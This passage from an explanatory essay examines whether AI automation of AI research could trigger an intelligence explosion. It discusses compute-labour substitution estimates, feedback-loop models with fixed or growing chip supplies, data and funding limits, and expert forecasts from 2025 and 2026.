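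The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and considers it the better guide to a feedback loop. If he is right about the tasks, a one-point gain may help researchers more on one index than on the other. In a note for METR, two of the calibration's authors call it very loose and meant as a first draft.

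### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The calibration does not specify how labour and experimental compute combine, but any forecast of a long acceleration requires an assumption about this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and below 1 if each needs the other.

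Suppose AI can do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, software progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, in which case a fixed human staff could have produced explosive progress without AI. For example, with φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, progress becomes explosive if σ is above 1 and fades if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily compute and labour can replace each other, the more a company's compute per employee should rise in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. By this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

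The other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, each experiment gets more expensive as those runs grow, even though chips get cheaper. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

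Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute they used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second model requires data on the number of frontier-sized experiments, but a fixed ratio makes that number constant by assumption. The second model's estimate therefore depends mostly on how staff numbers changed.

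Cunningham and colleagues report a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same size every year would not affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. When they used only data since 2020, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. The estimates for the experiments model stayed near or below zero in all of their main checks.

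How far σ is below 1 may matter more than whether it is below 1. If labour and chips are equally important inputs and the supply of chips is fixed, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 300-fold if σ is 0.89, but only 1.26-fold if it is 0.25.

Which model is closer to the truth depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this predictive accuracy as constant, but AI systems doing research might improve it. The data can't show whether they would, because people did nearly all the research in the period it covers.

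More recent evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a weaker bottleneck. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

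### Fixed chips and growing chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research. If the number of chips is fixed, their answer depends on whether the return to software research is above or below 1. They also consider two obstacles that this return leaves out: the increasing compute needed to find better algorithms and the time needed to train each new system.

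Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates such a laboratory, with an AI workforce that grows in proportion to the quality of its software. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from additional compute, then holds all compute constant. Software progress therefore has to double to match the old overall pace. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought reaches superintelligence in about a year if software progress keeps accelerating.

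Given the calibration's inputs, progress might not accelerate. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or the growth rate falls. But if labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort only 1.41-fold, so progress slows with each doubling. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, research effort has to rise only 1.39-fold per doubling of efficiency, and progress barely accelerates.

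Even the weaker loop raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency for as long as the chip supply keeps growing. Suppose chips triple every year and the return is 1. Before automation, with staff also tripling, efficiency triples each year. Once AI does all the research, efficiency growth settles at a steady ninefold a year, which is double the earlier exponential growth rate. If chips instead grow 2.5-fold a year, it settles at about 6.3-fold.

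The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also lets AI help pay for chips and do research in hardware and other sectors. It represents the loops as a table of numbers, each measuring how strongly one input speeds up the growth of another. Acceleration sustains itself when the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1. The model's explosion within six years is consistent with a loop that fades when chips are fixed, because in this model AI helps to increase and improve the chips.

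Cunningham and colleagues adapt this approach to a single company or the whole economy. They add two loops to the research loop, one in which revenue buys compute for larger training runs and one in which it buys compute for research. Their formula gives a rough estimate of the loops' strengths. AI companies' revenue has tripled each year while the best index score has risen about 15 points a year, so each additional point has coincided with about 7% more revenue. The table is based on the assumptions that spending on chips rises in line with revenue, that chip prices stay the same, and that compute accounts for half of research effort.

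| Source of computing power | Total strength if uplift of 4 raises all research effort | Total strength if uplift of 4 raises only labour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply of chips | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Revenue buys chips, half of revenue growth comes from better models | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Revenue buys chips, all revenue growth comes from better models | 1.28 | 1.00 |

With fixed chips, the loop's total is well below the threshold of 1 in both columns. With chips bought from revenue, it could be above or below. The last row is probably too high, since some revenue growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. Rising chip prices and slow factory construction would also hold back the economic loops, so even a total above 1 could mean an acceleration over many years rather than an explosion within months.

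Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run models, so the same chips support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total past the threshold when the research loop alone is too weak. They think the research loop is currently weak, because agents quickly stopped making progress in METR's NanoGPT tests.

### Data, training scale and money

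All these estimates could turn out too high if capability depends on something that better algorithms can't supply, such as better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers have filtered their pretraining text more carefully and paid for large amounts of material for later training. They can remove bad text only once, so the gain from filtering won't repeat.

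Later training may be easier to extend, since AI can help create the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues have argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease a data shortage. A data limit seems most likely in work where AI can't generate its own examples and check the answers.

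A more direct problem is that the calibration leaves out Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many improvements work best in large training runs. If half of the measured benefit depended on ever larger runs, the effect of efficiency on capability would fall from 6.5 to about 3.3 and the threshold would rise from 15% to 31%.

Money limits how long companies can keep enlarging these runs. Spending that starts at 1% of a country's economy and triples every year would reach 81% after four years. Companies can't keep up that pace unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Cheaper chips would delay the limit, but Cunningham and colleagues think investment in AI research could "run out of GDP".

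Political opposition could slow the expansion sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Delays like these would matter much less if labour could replace compute, because AI researchers could then keep making progress with the chips they already had.

### The forecasts of 2025

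METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year, tripling its exponential growth rate would raise that to about 2,200-fold a year. If algorithms had supplied half of the old growth and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to become five times as fast.

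The forecasts predate the acceleration at Anthropic, so they are now weak evidence against a threefold speed-up. METR's central estimate for that company is already a 1.9-fold speed-up, although it covers only one developer and well-specified tasks.

More recent forecasters have also been surprised. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. After METR's report, every member of the team expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The failed prediction is a reason to take faster acceleration seriously, but also to doubt that any revised model can predict its timing precisely.
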